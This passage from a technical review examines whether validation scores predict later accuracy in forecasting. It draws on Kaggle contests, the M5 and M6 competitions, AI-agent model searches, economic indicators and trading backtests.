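Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 entries. If contestants had overfitted to the public data, their public scores would have kept improving while their private scores stalled. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, public and private scores nearly always improved together. In most of these contests, the average difference between the scores was within two percentage points, and it was about as often negative as positive. Five contests had larger differences, but each had either a very small test set or public and private data from different distributions.

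The top 10% of entries showed some signs of overfitting, but the effect was usually below one percentage point of accuracy. The results suggest that a test set of at least 10,000 examples gives reasonable protection against overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores in Kaggle contests generally move together, although with considerable variance.

This is weak evidence about forecasting. Roelofs and colleagues describe Kaggle's public and private data as randomly mixed, and they don't report how many of the 120 contests, if any, split the data by date. They treated contests with different public and private distributions as outliers, and left out regression contests, where the target is a number such as sales.

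One of the outliers used brain recordings from seven people and put different people in the public and private data. A reviewer of the paper by Roelofs and colleagues argued that this split was the realistic one, since a deployed model would face new people. In the reviewer's experience, overfitting from reuse is especially troublesome in such cases. Forecasting contests are similar because their private data come from a new period, and the scores alone can't distinguish overfitting from changed conditions.

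Bojer and Meldgaard found no substantial overfitting in six Kaggle forecasting contests, even though contestants repeatedly used the same validation window to choose inputs and settings. They suggest that the public leaderboard helped, because contestants could take it as a warning to stop if their public score got worse while their own validation error improved.

Miller's results also suggest that changing data is a greater danger than overfitting. Miller built a new test set for a popular question-answering benchmark, using the same procedure as the original, and found no overfitting after more than five years of heavy use. But when the questions came from different kinds of text, all models scored considerably lower, although their ranking often stayed the same.

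### Searches by AI agents

AI agents can now try hundreds of models in a single search. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 Kaggle contests for up to 72 hours. When the agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores, their average percentile rank against human contestants was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. When the researchers fixed the splits and hid the answers, the average rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. Choosing the final model on data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on fresh data, so the researchers attribute the lack of improvement in the first setup to inconsistent scoring rather than memorisation. The chosen models still ranked about four percentile points below the models that scored best on the test data. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments with yes-or-no feedback,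 validation and test accuracy differed by at most 1.9 percentage points on five classification datasets. But when they gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, the gap exceeded 10% of the score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Neither study split its data by time, so these figures don't show how large the gap would be on later data.

### Tuning on the benchmark's test set

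In research on long-horizon forecasting, the test data are usually public, and many researchers use them to choose model settings. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* criticises this practice and measures its effect when the setting is the look-back length, the number of past values the model receives. The experiment covers three neural networks, seven datasets and four horizons from 96 to 720 steps. The authors chose among four or five look-back lengths, once by test error and once by validation error. The table compares the resulting test errors over the 28 combinations of dataset and horizon.

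| | SFNN (the paper's own model) | DUET | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times best, tuned on test data | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| Times best, tuned on validation data | 24 | 3 | 1 |
| Average increase in squared error with validation tuning | 1.7% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Largest increase | 14% | 16% | 42% |

The increase is the regret from choosing the look-back length on validation data. A real forecaster can't avoid this regret, but a researcher who tunes on the test data leaves it out of the reported error.

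The practice also affected how the models compared, because some gained more from it than others. The best model changed in nine of the 28 cases, not counting one where two models had tied. SFNN came out best overall either way, but a reader interested in one dataset could easily have picked a different model. Researchers who tune several settings on the test data search much more widely than this, so their published errors are probably further below what a forecaster would achieve.

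## The M5 competition: validation scores against the final result

In the M5 accuracy competition of 2020, thousands of teams worked with the same retail data. They could validate their forecasts on a public leaderboard, but got no feedback on the later month used for final scoring. Researchers have since rerun some of the leading methods on other months, which helps show whether good validation or luck explains the results.

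### The contest

*The M5 Accuracy competition* (2020), by the organisers Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, describes a Kaggle contest in which teams forecast 28 days of daily unit sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores, a total of 30,490 series. Teams also had prices, a calendar of holidays and events, and the days on which each state allowed purchases with food benefits.

The day numbers match those of the shop in earlier sections. Teams started with sales data for days 1 to 1,913, which ended on 24 April 2016. Days 1,914 to 1,941 were the public period. Until 31 May 2020, a team could submit up to five entries a day and see each one's score for that period. The organisers then released the sales for the public period and switched off the leaderboard. Teams had until 30 June to forecast days 1,942 to 1,969, which ran from 23 May to 19 June 2016. Each team could nominate one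 entry. If a team nominated none, Kaggle used its entry with the best public score.

Teams could retrain on the public period, which avoided the extra delay that had made the public leaderboard misleading in the Bimbo contest. The public and final periods were adjacent and equally long, but they contained different events, such as Mother's Day in the public period and Memorial Day in the final one. 5,507 teams made 88,136 submissions, 78% of them while the leaderboard was running.

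### The weighted error

The scoring starts from the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), a squared version of the MASE:

$$\text{RMSSE} = \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{S}}$$

The RMSE covers the 28 forecast days, and *S* is the average squared change in sales from one training day to the next, starting from the product's first sale. In the earlier example with four days of loaf sales and three forecasts, the RMSSE is 1.71. The organisers chose squared errors because many products sell nothing on most days, and absolute errors would reward forecasts close to zero.

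Teams submitted forecasts only for individual products in individual stores. The organisers added these up into forecasts for larger groups, such as a department, a store or a state. This gave 12 levels with 42,840 series, from the 30,490 product-store series up to a single series of total sales. The final score is the weighted RMSSE:

$$\text{WRMSSE} = \sum_{i=1}^{42{,}840} w_i\,\text{RMSSE}_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{12}\cdot\frac{R_i}{R}$$

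$R_i$ is the revenue from series *i* over the last 28 days of training data, and *R* is the total revenue. The weights at each level add up to 1/12, so the single series of total sales counts as much as all 30,490 product-store series together.

This makes errors that many products share very costly. If $e_i$ is the error for product-store series *i*, the expected squared error of the total is

$$E\left[\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big)^2\right] = \sum_i E[e_i^2] + \sum_{i \ne j} E[e_i e_j]$$

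Independent errors largely cancel, so the second sum is close to zero. But if a model forecasts every product slightly too high, all of the roughly 930 million terms in the second sum are positive. Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, point out that models trained on the product-store series minimise only the first sum.

The winner's WRMSSE was 0.520. This is the average of its scores at 12 levels of aggregation, which ranged from 0.199 for total sales to 0.966 for individual products summed over all stores. The organisers' best benchmark scored about 0.67, and only 415 teams (7.5%) beat it. That benchmark applied exponential smoothing to each product-store series and added up the forecasts.

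### Teams that did not nominate their best entry

Makridakis and colleagues also looked at each team's best entry from any point in the contest. With those entries, 672 teams (12.2%) would have beaten the benchmark. So 257 of these teams (38%) ended up with a different entry that did not beat it.

The counts are larger for the naive forecast, which 3,510 teams beat with at least one entry but only 2,666 beat with the entry that counted. So at least 844 teams, or 15% of the field, were not scored on their best entry. The true share must be higher, because this figure excludes teams whose best and final entries differed but fell on the same side of the naive forecast. Most teams made only one submission, so they had no choice of entry.

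The organisers think that misleading validation scores were probably to blame, which is plausible, but there are other explanations. More than half the teams (2,939) submitted nothing after the public phase, so some may have lost interest and let Kaggle choose for them. Luck also partly determines which of many similar entries scores best. The organisers don't report how much the wrong choices raised WRMSSE, so their figures measure selection accuracy but not regret.

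### Agreement between rankings

The organisers don't report the correlation between public and final ranks, which would be the most direct evidence of how well the public leaderboard predicted the final result. Such a correlation would exclude the 1,134 teams that joined only after the public phase. Ma and Fildes say the two rankings were very different, but they don't give a figure either.

The closest published comparison is by Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*. They compared the 50 best teams' ranks on the first 14 days of the final period with their ranks on the last 14. They also divided the product-store series at random into two halves, 76 times, and compared the teams' ranks on the two halves over the full 28 days.

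| Comparison of the top 50 teams | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|
| First and last 14 days, WRMSSE | −0.14 |
| First and last 14 days, total sales only | 0.24 |
| First and last 14 days, product-store series only | 0.74 |
| Random halves of the series, WRMSSE | 0.56 |
| Random halves of the series, product-store series only | 0.93 |

For the top five teams alone, the correlation between random halves was only 0.29.

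The correlation of −0.14 is probably too low for the field as a whole. Teams reached the top 50 on their combined results for both halves of the month, so a team that did badly in the first half had to do well in the second, which lowers the correlation. The two halves also test different horizons. But the same kind of selection affects the random halves of the series, which still had a correlation of 0.56. The ranking therefore changed much more between different days, which also meant different horizons, than between different products.

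The difference between levels is consistent with the weighting. The ranking of teams is fairly steady at the product-store level because thousands of separate errors average out, but total sales is a single series, so one unusual fortnight can reorder the whole ranking.

### How the top five validated

The table shows how the five prize-winning teams validated their models. Nearly all the leading teams used LightGBM, a program for gradient boosting.

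| Place | WRMSSE | Forecasts | Validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | Average of six LightGBM models for each series | Last 4 windows of 28 days |
| 2 | 0.528 | Average of five LightGBM models, adjusted to a forecast of total sales | Last 4 windows |
| 3 | 0.536 | Average of 43 neural networks | Last 14 windows |
| 4 | 0.536 | A LightGBM model for each store and week of the horizon | Last 5 windows |
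| 5 | 0.536 | A LightGBM model for each department, rescaled to recent sales | Random sample of 500 days |

Four of the five used several recent windows, each as long as the forecast horizon, similar to rolling-origin evaluation. The third-placed team's 14 windows cover 392 days and so include every season. The fifth-placed entrant, Alan Lahoud, used a random sample of days to decide when to stop training, which ignores time order. Lahoud's final score still matched the third-placed team's to three decimal places.

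The winner was YeonJun In, an undergraduate in South Korea. *Simple averaging of direct and recursive forecasts via partial pooling* (In and Jung, 2022) describes the winning method, which averages forecasts from two kinds of model. A recursive model forecasts one day ahead, then uses that forecast as a known value to forecast the next day, and so on for 28 days. A direct model forecasts each day without using its own earlier forecasts. YeonJun In trained both kinds on three groupings of the data (by store, by store and category, and by store and department), which gave six forecasts for every series.

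For each model, In calculated the mean and standard deviation of the error over the four windows. The mean estimates how accurate a model is, and the standard deviation shows how much its accuracy changes from month to month. According to the organisers, the recursive models had the lower mean error but were less stable, so In averaged both kinds instead of choosing one.

The standard deviation shows how far to trust the mean. If a model's error has a standard deviation of 0.09 across windows, the mean of four independent windows has a standard error of 0.045, which is nearly the gap between first place and fiftieth. For choosing between two models, the standard deviation of the difference between their errors would be a better guide, as in the Diebold–Mariano test. Either standard deviation is a rough estimate with only four windows.

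### A multiplier that helped in one month and hurt in the next

Many contestants improved their public score by multiplying all their forecasts by a constant slightly above 1, which they called a magic number. In the final period, a factor below 1 worked better.

To see why such a small change matters, suppose a chain sells 10,000 units a day on average, with unpredictable variation that has a standard deviation of 300. A forecast that is 3% too high has an RMSE of 424. Multiplying it by 0.97 removes almost all the bias and cuts the RMSE to 300. If the chain had instead chosen a multiplier of 1.03 based on the previous month, the RMSE would be 679. For a single product that sells one unit a day with a standard deviation of 1, a 3% bias raises the RMSE by less than 0.1%.

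A multiplier is a single setting with a large effect on the upper levels of the WRMSSE, and a contestant needs only a few entries to find the best value for the public period. That value mostly corrects the model's bias in those 28 days. It works in the final test period only if the model has a similar bias there, and in the M5 the bias changed direction.

Nasios and Vogklis (2023) report in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* that their team finished 21st. They found afterwards that multiplying their forecasts by 0.97 would have won the contest, but there had been no sign of this in their validation results.

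The second-placed entrant, Matthias Anderer, changed how the models were trained instead of multiplying their forecasts. *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts* (Anderer and Li, 2021) describes a weight λ, applied in training to errors where the forecast was too low. Values above 1 push forecasts up, and values below 1 push them down. With hindsight, the best λ for the public period was 1.16, which gave a WRMSSE of 0.529. For the final period, Anderer averaged five models with λ between 0.90 and 0.99 and scored 0.528.

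Anderer had no sales data from the final period with which to choose those values. N-BEATS, a neural network trained on past sales of large groups of products, forecast total sales. Anderer then looked for the λ that brought the sum of the product-level forecasts closest to this total. This avoided carrying the public period's bias into the final month, but it worked only because N-BEATS correctly predicted the direction of total sales.

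That may have been partly luck. In Ma and Fildes' tests, the N-BEATS forecast of total sales had an RMSSE of 0.344 in the final period. Anderer's entry, which had been adjusted to match that forecast, was much more accurate on the same series, with 0.186. N-BEATS did even worse in the public period, with 0.585.

Hewamalage and colleagues tested how far multipliers could change the contest's ranking by giving each of the top 50 teams the multiplier that would have been best for it in the final period. The new ranking had a correlation with the original of only 0.62 on total sales, compared with 0.98 on product-store series.

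### The same methods in other months

Ma and Fildes asked whether the leading approach was better in general or only in the month that decided the contest. They tested five models on five consecutive 28-day windows, the last two of which were the public and final periods. According to the paper's day numbers, the windows run from 1 February to 19 June 2016, although its text gives 1 January as the start.

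Two of the models were versions of the leading approach, one recursive and one direct. Both were LightGBM models trained on all 30,490 product-store series together, with inputs taken from the winning entry. A third, "middle-out" model used LightGBM to forecast the 70 combinations of store and department, then divided each forecast among products by their share of sales in the previous four weeks. The other two were local regressions that used different methods to make the forecasts add up across levels. The table gives the WRMSSE of every model except the second regression, which did worse than the first in every window.

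| Days | Recursive | Direct | Middle-out | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,830–1,857 | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.534 | 0.852 |
| 1,858–1,885 | 0.669 | 0.683 | 0.631 | 0.706 |
| 1,886–1,913 | 0.658 | 0.515 | 0.509 | 0.592 |
| 1,914–1,941 (public) | 0.477 | 0.652 | 0.576 | 0.661 |
| 1,942–1,969 (final) | 0.660 | 0.510 | 0.567 | 0.669 |

The recursive model was easily the best in the public period, but its error was 38% higher in the final period, barely better than the contest's benchmark. The direct model's error instead fell in the final period, to 0.510, which would have won the contest. But the direct model averaged 0.633 over the four earlier windows, compared with 0.600 for the recursive model and 0.563 for the middle-out model, so a team that validated properly on those windows would have had no reason to submit it.

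The middle-out model was the best in three of the five windows and second in the other two. Its average score over the four earlier windows was within 0.005 of its final score, so validation estimated its error closely. That final score would have placed it about 35th in the competition.

Product-store results showed hardly any such instability. The recursive model was the best of the five in every window, with errors between 0.814 and 0.867, and both LightGBM models trained on product-store series always beat the local regressions. The large swings came from the upper levels. On total sales, the recursive model's RMSSE rose from 0.213 in the public period to 0.537 in the final one, while the direct model's fell from 0.565 to 0.188. Ma and Fildes trace this to the correlation between errors on different products, which for the recursive model was unusually low in the public period and high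 in the final one.

They conclude that the inconsistency makes the final ranking "somewhat of a lottery". They also quote the fourth-placed team, which used a variant of the direct model and was very surprised to place so high. The team scored 0.630, 0.656, 0.509 and 0.613 on the four earlier windows and 0.535 in the final period.

### Choosing among the winner's six models

Ma and Fildes also reran the winner's code on the same five windows, so we can check what different validation schemes would have chosen. The means and standard deviations below are calculated from their scores on the four windows before the final period.

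| Model | Public period | Mean of four windows | Standard deviation | Final period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, by store | 0.474 | 0.606 | 0.092 | 0.667 |
| Recursive, by store and category | 0.513 | 0.588 | 0.057 | 0.579 |
| Recursive, by store and department | 0.569 | 0.584 | 0.029 | 0.548 |
| Direct, by store | 0.773 | 0.698 | 0.099 | 0.525 |
| Direct, by store and category | 0.757 | 0.732 | 0.094 | 0.547 |
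| Direct, by store and department | 0.852 | 0.770 | 0.102 | 0.599 |
| Average of all six | 0.634 | 0.600 | 0.055 | 0.518 |

Choosing by the public period alone would have selected the first model, which turned out to be the worst of the six, with a regret of 0.142, or 27% of the best model's error. Choosing by the mean over four windows would have selected the third model, with a regret of 0.023, or 4%. Using more windows therefore prevented a very bad choice, though it did not find the best model.

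The validation ranking of the six models still did not predict their final ranking. Spearman's correlation between the two was −0.43 for the public period and −0.03 for the mean of four windows. For days 1,886 to 1,913, the window just before the public period, the correlation was 0.94, and a team using that window would have picked the best model. But the team could not have known in advance to trust this window, and six related models are too few to conclude much from these correlations.

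In this rerun, the recursive models were better on average, as In had found, but they were not less stable. All three had a smaller standard deviation than any of the direct models. In's windows or settings may have been slightly different. Choosing by either the mean or the standard deviation in this rerun would have selected the recursive model by store and department, which would have finished around 11th.

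Averaging all six models did better than that in the final period, and slightly better than the best single model, although its mean over the four validation windows was slightly worse (0.600 against 0.584). The recursive and direct models tended to fail in different months, so the average was never as bad as the worst of them, which is a sound reason to combine models. But no one could have predicted the size of the gain in the final period from the validation scores.

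### Did good validation decide the result?

Makridakis and colleagues list effective validation among the main lessons of the M5 competition. They report that the top four teams and the vast majority of the top 50 validated on at least the last four 28-day windows. Makridakis and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation of performance on new data.

Descriptions were available for only 17 of the top 50 methods, and for very few others. If most of the remaining 5,457 teams also validated on several recent windows, the practice can't explain why the top 50 did better. If few of them did, it might, but the winners also had better models and probably spent more time on them. That 257 teams had a good entry that didn't count is evidence that choosing an entry was hard, but it doesn't show which validation scheme would have helped, because nobody knows what those teams used.

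The 21st-placed team validated carefully, and its average validation score was close to its final score. Nasios and Vogklis used three windows: the public period; days 1,886 to 1,913; and a window exactly 52 weeks before the final period. They chose these to represent both recent conditions and the season. (The training range they print for the first window overlaps it, but this is probably a misprint, since their LightGBM models scored about the same there as Ma and Fildes' recursive model did without an overlap.) Their blend of models scored 0.531, 0.519 and 0.598, an average of 0.549. Its final score was 0.552 by their account and 0.557 in the organisers' table.

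They present the close match as a sign that their method was sound. The estimate was certainly good, but with three scores so far apart, a match within 0.01 also took some luck. They finished 21st, and the winner's estimate was much worse than theirs. In Ma and Fildes' rerun, the winning combination's error averaged 0.600 over the four earlier windows and fell to 0.518 in the final one. The fourth-placed team's error fell by a similar amount.

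This pattern is expected when the winner has the lowest of thousands of scores on one window. The selection bias that makes the best validation score too good also applies to the final score, because a team needed a favourable month as well as a good model to come first. The final month wasn't easier for every model, since the recursive model did worse in it than its earlier average and the middle-out model did about the same.

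The leading teams' scores were so close that luck could have had a large effect on their ranking. First place scored 0.520 and fiftieth scored 0.576, a gap of 0.056. Across the five windows, the difference between the winner's combination and the middle-out model had a standard deviation of 0.052, roughly the gap between first place and 43rd. Under the noise model for a single window, random variation was about as large as the spread of scores among the leading teams.

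Kolassa (2021) adds in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* that contests encourage risky forecasts. Finishing 50th instead of 20th matters little to a contestant, so it makes sense to submit a forecast that might reach the top ten even if it might also do badly. A retailer has reason to avoid that risk because it has to use every month's forecast.

Luck doesn't fully explain the results, however. The top 50 all beat the benchmark by at least 14%, and Kolassa argues that overfitting alone cannot account for the consistent success of gradient boosting. Ma and Fildes' product-store results support this argument. Hewamalage and colleagues also expect broad conclusions about types of model to hold, even though small differences in the ranking may not.

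The retest covers only a few methods over five adjacent months at one retailer, so it can't show how the whole top 50 would have ranked at another time. Ma and Fildes built the middle-out model after the contest, when the sales for all five windows were public, and they note that the approach depends on picking a suitable level to forecast. Their comparison may therefore overstate its accuracy.

They recommend that future contests score entries on several test windows. Over all five windows, the middle-out model had an average WRMSSE of 0.563, compared with 0.584 for the winner's combination. The winner's combination had the higher error in each of the first four windows, once by only 0.001, and the lower error in the fifth, which decided the prize.

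## Evidence from other contests, economics and trading

The M5 results come from one retailer over a few months. In other settings, past accuracy has sometimes predicted accuracy on later data and sometimes not predicted it at all.

### Six Kaggle contests

Bojer and Meldgaard read the forum posts of the top 25 entrants in each of six forecasting contests held between 2014 and 2018. Most leading entrants validated on a single holdout the same length as the forecast horizon. In the Favorita contest, the top three all did this, while the fourth-placed entrant withheld a share of the series instead. Another contestant tuned settings with k-fold cross-validation, keeping each series within a single fold, and then measured accuracy on two consecutive 16-day holdouts. In the Recruit contest, the seventh- and eighth-placed entrants used ordinary k-fold.

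A single holdout was therefore good enough to win, but a review of winners can't show whether it was better than the alternatives without knowing which schemes the losers used. If nine in ten contestants used a holdout and the choice of scheme made no difference, the top eight would include about seven holdout users on average. Two k-fold users among the eight would be slightly more than expected.

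Many of the top 25 never described their methods, and Kaggle did not release the test data, so Bojer and Meldgaard could not run significance tests. They judge that chance could explain the gap between first and 25th place in Favorita, Recruit and Walmart's contest on sales around storms. In the other three contests, the winner led the runner-up by more than 2.5%.

The storm contest was also an unusual forecasting task. The organisers had removed the days around each storm from the sales records, and contestants could see later sales when they filled these gaps. Validation windows taken from the middle of the series would match that task better than a holdout at the end.

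Public and private leaderboard ranks are more direct evidence than the habits of winners. In Walmart's first contest, the same entrant came first on both leaderboards, which the blog post *Learnings from Kaggle Forecasting Competitions* takes as a sign that the win was not a fluke. This is only one entrant, and the two rankings would agree more easily if they covered the same weeks. But the winner's lead was comfortable enough that one model from the winning ensemble would have won on its own, according to Bojer and Meldgaard.

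### From one contest to the next

A method's record in one contest is also a kind of validation score for the next, and the Kaggle evidence is fairly encouraging. The winner of the Favorita contest used a neural network design that had come sixth in the Wikipedia contest. Kalman filters, a classical method that updates its estimates with each new observation, came eighth in the Wikipedia contest and 33rd in Recruit, only 2.4% behind the winner. The neural networks from the Wikipedia and Favorita contests did slightly worse in Recruit, with errors about 2% above the winner's. Bojer and Meldgaard suggest that this was because Recruit had less than a hundredth as much data.

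They also published nine predictions for the M5 before it ended. They correctly expected global models, ensembles and gradient boosting to do well. They also expected the top ensembles to mix gradient boosting with neural networks, but the winner averaged only gradient boosting models.

The M competitions, which include the M5, have each had a different winner. Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022), in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, asked forecasting experts why. Most pointed to differences between the datasets, and some mentioned better methods or luck. One noted that the fourth-placed approach in the M4 came 47th in the M5, which is still in the top 1% of more than 5,000 teams. The expert chose this example in hindsight and may have picked a favourable case, but it fits the Kaggle pattern, in which a method's general quality carried over better than its exact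 place.

### Validation design in the Wikipedia contest

Contestants in the 2017 Wikipedia contest forecast about 145,000 series of daily views. Suilin (2018), *kaggle web traffic*, describes two validation schemes that the winner tried. A side-by-side split trains a network on some series and validates it on the others over the same dates. A walk-forward split uses all the series and moves the validation window forward by one forecast horizon.

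With the side-by-side split, validation error closely followed training error but was "almost uncorrelated" with accuracy on later data. A likely reason is that the training and validation pages covered the same dates. If a holiday or a news story changes the traffic on many pages, a network can learn the change from the training pages and use it to predict the same dates on the validation pages. The series-wise validation described earlier avoids this problem because it scores the withheld series on later dates.

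Suilin preferred the walk-forward split but found that it left the most recent data out of training. With 300 days of history and a 100-day horizon, a network would take days 1 to 100 as inputs and learn to forecast days 101 to 200, leaving days 201 to 300 for validation. Suilin therefore used validation only to tune the network, and trained the final version on all the data without validation.

Suilin still had to decide when to stop training. Accuracy fluctuated widely from step to step, and validation results were only very weakly correlated with results on later data. Suilin used validation to find a broad range, from 10,500 to 11,500 training steps, and saved the network at ten points within it. Suilin did this from three random starting points and averaged the forecasts of all 30 saved networks. The averaged forecasts had roughly the same error on the leaderboard as on validation data.

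So validation estimated the error well and found the right region, but could not identify the best network within it, as we should expect when the candidates are nearly equal. An automated search over the network's settings had the same difficulty. Four of the settings it found had validation errors between 0.3549 and 0.3552, a difference of 0.1%, although the networks had between 122 and 243 units and used 84 to 269 days of history. Suilin's instructions for reproducing the winning entry use a setting chosen by hand.

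### The M6 investment contest

In a live contest, entries close before the data exist, so contestants cannot overfit to the test period or use information leaked from it. The M6, which ran for a year from early 2022, worked this way. ECMWF's *The AI Weather Quest* describes a live weather forecasting contest that ranks teams separately for successive periods from autumn 2025.

Teams in the M6 competition chose how to invest in 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds before each of 12 four-week rounds, and could bet on prices rising or falling. The International Institute of Forecasters' *Announcing the M6 forecasting competition* (2022) explains that the organisers used several rounds to separate skill from luck. They scored each team by its total return divided by the standard deviation of its daily returns, a version of the Sharpe ratio, the usual measure of return relative to risk.

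Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, tested whether the 163 teams that took part for the whole year differed in their expected Sharpe ratios. In simulated contests between 163 equally skilled teams, the standard test found differences in skill every time, because a year of daily returns is too short to estimate how so many portfolios move together. Staněk therefore calculated new thresholds by repeating the test with the teams' positions randomly reversed, which removes any skill. With these thresholds, the *p*-value for the real contest was 0.926, so there was no evidence that any team was better than another.

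Simulated portfolios chosen at random also produced scores as extreme as those in the contest. Only 1% of teams scored above 26.2 in the contest, and the equivalent threshold averaged 29.8 in the simulations.

The spread of the scores gives some evidence about persistence between rounds. If $X_m$ is a team's score in round *m*, then across teams

$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_m X_m\Big) = \sum_m \text{Var}(X_m) + \sum_{m \neq l} \text{Cov}(X_m, X_l)$$

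The score for the whole year is roughly the sum of the 12 round scores. The teams' scores had standard deviations between 2.1 and 5.9 in the individual rounds. The standard deviation for the year would be about 14.4 if the rounds were unrelated, and larger if the same teams had kept doing well. It was actually 9.4, which implies an average correlation of about −0.05 between any two rounds. As a check on the approximation, the same calculation for the random portfolios gives 14.2, close to the 13.2 in Staněk's simulations.

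Good results in one round therefore did not lead to good results in others. The correlation was probably slightly negative because the market changed direction several times. A team that always bet on rising prices would do well in some rounds and badly in others.

The teams may still have differed in skill. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1. If two teams with unrelated returns had true ratios of 0 and 1, a large difference in skill, an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 16 years of results.

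Rank was also a poor measure of skill because tactics could improve it. In simulations, Staněk found that a team with no ability to predict returns could raise its chance of a top place by adjusting how closely its portfolio resembled its rivals', depending on its current rank. A leader who copies the nearest rival is hard to overtake, while a trailing team can't catch up by holding the same assets as the leader.

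### Economic indicators in two periods

Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, tested how well up to 43 indicators predicted growth and inflation in each of seven rich countries, using data from 1959 to 1999. Most of the indicators were asset prices, such as interest rates, exchange rates and share prices.

For each indicator, they started with an autoregression, which forecasts growth or inflation from its own past values, and added the indicator's past values. They refitted this model every quarter on the data up to that date, as in a rolling origin with an expanding training set. They then divided the model's mean squared error by the plain autoregression's, separately for 1971–84 and 1985–99. A ratio below 1 means that the indicator improved the forecasts.

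The table gives their results for forecasts four quarters ahead that use asset prices as indicators. Each row covers 211 combinations of indicator, country and target. The correlation is between the logarithms of the two ratios.

| | Helped in 1971–84 | Helped in 1985–99 | Helped in both | Expected in both if unrelated | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 25% | 36% | 6% | 9% | −0.22 |
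| Output | 31% | 26% | 10% | 8% | −0.21 |

Over all 1,080 combinations, including indicators other than asset prices, the correlation between performance in the first period and the second was −0.08. An economist who picked the best indicators of the first period would have done no better in the second than one who picked at random. The negative correlations may not mean much, because many combinations share a country or an indicator, but there is no sign of the positive correlation that a forecaster needs.

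The best-known case is the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Adding it to the model for US output growth multiplied the squared error by 0.48 in the first period and by 2.51 in the second.

Noise alone could produce some of these reversals, even if the true relations never changed. To check, Stock and Watson fitted a stable model to each of 788 combinations, generated artificial data from those models, and repeated the exercise. The middle half of the changes in the ratio between periods spanned 0.12 in the artificial data and 0.34 in the real data, so the relations themselves must have changed. In the earlier model of a single validation window, this corresponds to a *g* near zero. The two periods were already long, at 14 and 15 years, and making them longer would not have solved the problem.

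Averaging the forecasts worked much better than choosing among them. Stock and Watson took the forecasts from all the indicators, dropped the highest and lowest, and averaged the rest. For consumer price inflation, this average beat the autoregression in 41 of 42 combinations of country, horizon and period, and tied in the other. The indicators failed at different times, so their failures partly cancelled. When Stock and Watson added the same second predictor to every model, averaging helped less, probably because the models then tended to fail together.

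### Fit to past data

Many economists had judged indicators without withholding any data. They used a Granger causality test, which checks whether an indicator's past values improve the fit of a regression by more than chance. In Stock and Watson's data, 40% of the indicators passed this test for inflation, but only 9% beat the autoregression in both periods when forecasting two quarters ahead. For output, the figures were 44% and 12%. Indicators that passed were no more likely than the others to beat the autoregression in both periods, even though the test used the full sample, including the years used to score the forecasts.

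The M competitions, which began in 1982, had already given reason to doubt that models that fit past data closely will forecast well. According to Alroomi and colleagues, the main finding of the earlier contests was that simple methods did about as well as more complex ones. A complex model that contains a simple one as a special case can always fit the past at least as well, so if a close fit led to accurate forecasts, the complex methods should have won clearly.

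### 888 trading strategies

A backtest in finance applies a trading strategy to past prices to see how much it would have earned. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later performance for 888 strategies written by users of Quantopian, a website for developing trading algorithms. Each strategy had at least six months of results from after its development.

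The Sharpe ratio in the backtest was a weak predictor of the later Sharpe ratio, with an *R*² below 0.025 (a correlation below 0.16). Measures of risk, such as volatility, were more useful predictors. A machine-learning model that used many features of the backtest reached an *R*² of 0.17 on strategies it had not been trained on.

The weak correlation could be mostly due to noise rather than overfitting. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4. Suppose the backtests cover five years, which gives a standard error of 0.45, and the true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5 across strategies. The expected *R*² would then be only 0.06, even with no overfitting and no change in the market. If the true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.3, it would be 0.013.

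Noise also explains why risk carried over better than returns. With 126 days of data, one can estimate a strategy's volatility to within about 6%, but the estimate of its average return may have the wrong sign.

The number of backtests users ran provides better evidence of overfitting. Wiecki and colleagues found that the more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of its backtest results. Selection bias would produce this pattern, but users who ran many backtests may also have differed in other ways, such as writing more complicated strategies.

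### Why the results differ between fields

One difference is that the signal is stronger in the contests than in trading. Shops and websites have weekly patterns, holidays and promotions whose effects only a good model will learn. In the six Kaggle contests, the better of two naive forecasts had an error 36% to 291% higher than the winner's. Even imprecise validation can detect gaps that large. In financial markets, traders compete to exploit any visible pattern, which tends to remove it, so the true differences between strategies are small compared with the noise.

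Change over time was the main obstacle for the economic indicators. Some improved forecasts a great deal, and many of the improvements were statistically significant, so the signal was often real while it lasted. A longer record helps when the problem is noise, as in the M6, but not when a relation has ended. Retail patterns change too, but a retailer usually forecasts only a few weeks ahead and can retrain on last month's sales. Stock and Watson also refitted their models every quarter, but with an expanding training set, old data continues to affect the estimates after a relation has changed.

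The number of attempts matters most when it varies between candidates, as in the earlier example of 200 neural network settings against one smoothing model. The effect can be large in trading. If independent strategies with true Sharpe ratios of zero are each backtested on five years of data, the best of two will have a backtest Sharpe ratio of 0.25 on average, and the best of 1,000 will average 1.45.

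When candidates are similar, more of the noise cancels in a comparison between them, and a wrong choice does less harm. Suilin's networks all forecast the same pages from much the same inputs, so a surge in traffic raised all their errors, and choosing the wrong network made little difference. Trading strategies may hold quite different assets, and one can gain from the same event that ruins another. Most of the noise therefore remains when they are compared, and a bad choice can be expensive. The economic indicators also differed widely from one another, which made it risky to rely on any one of them but is also why their average was so effective.
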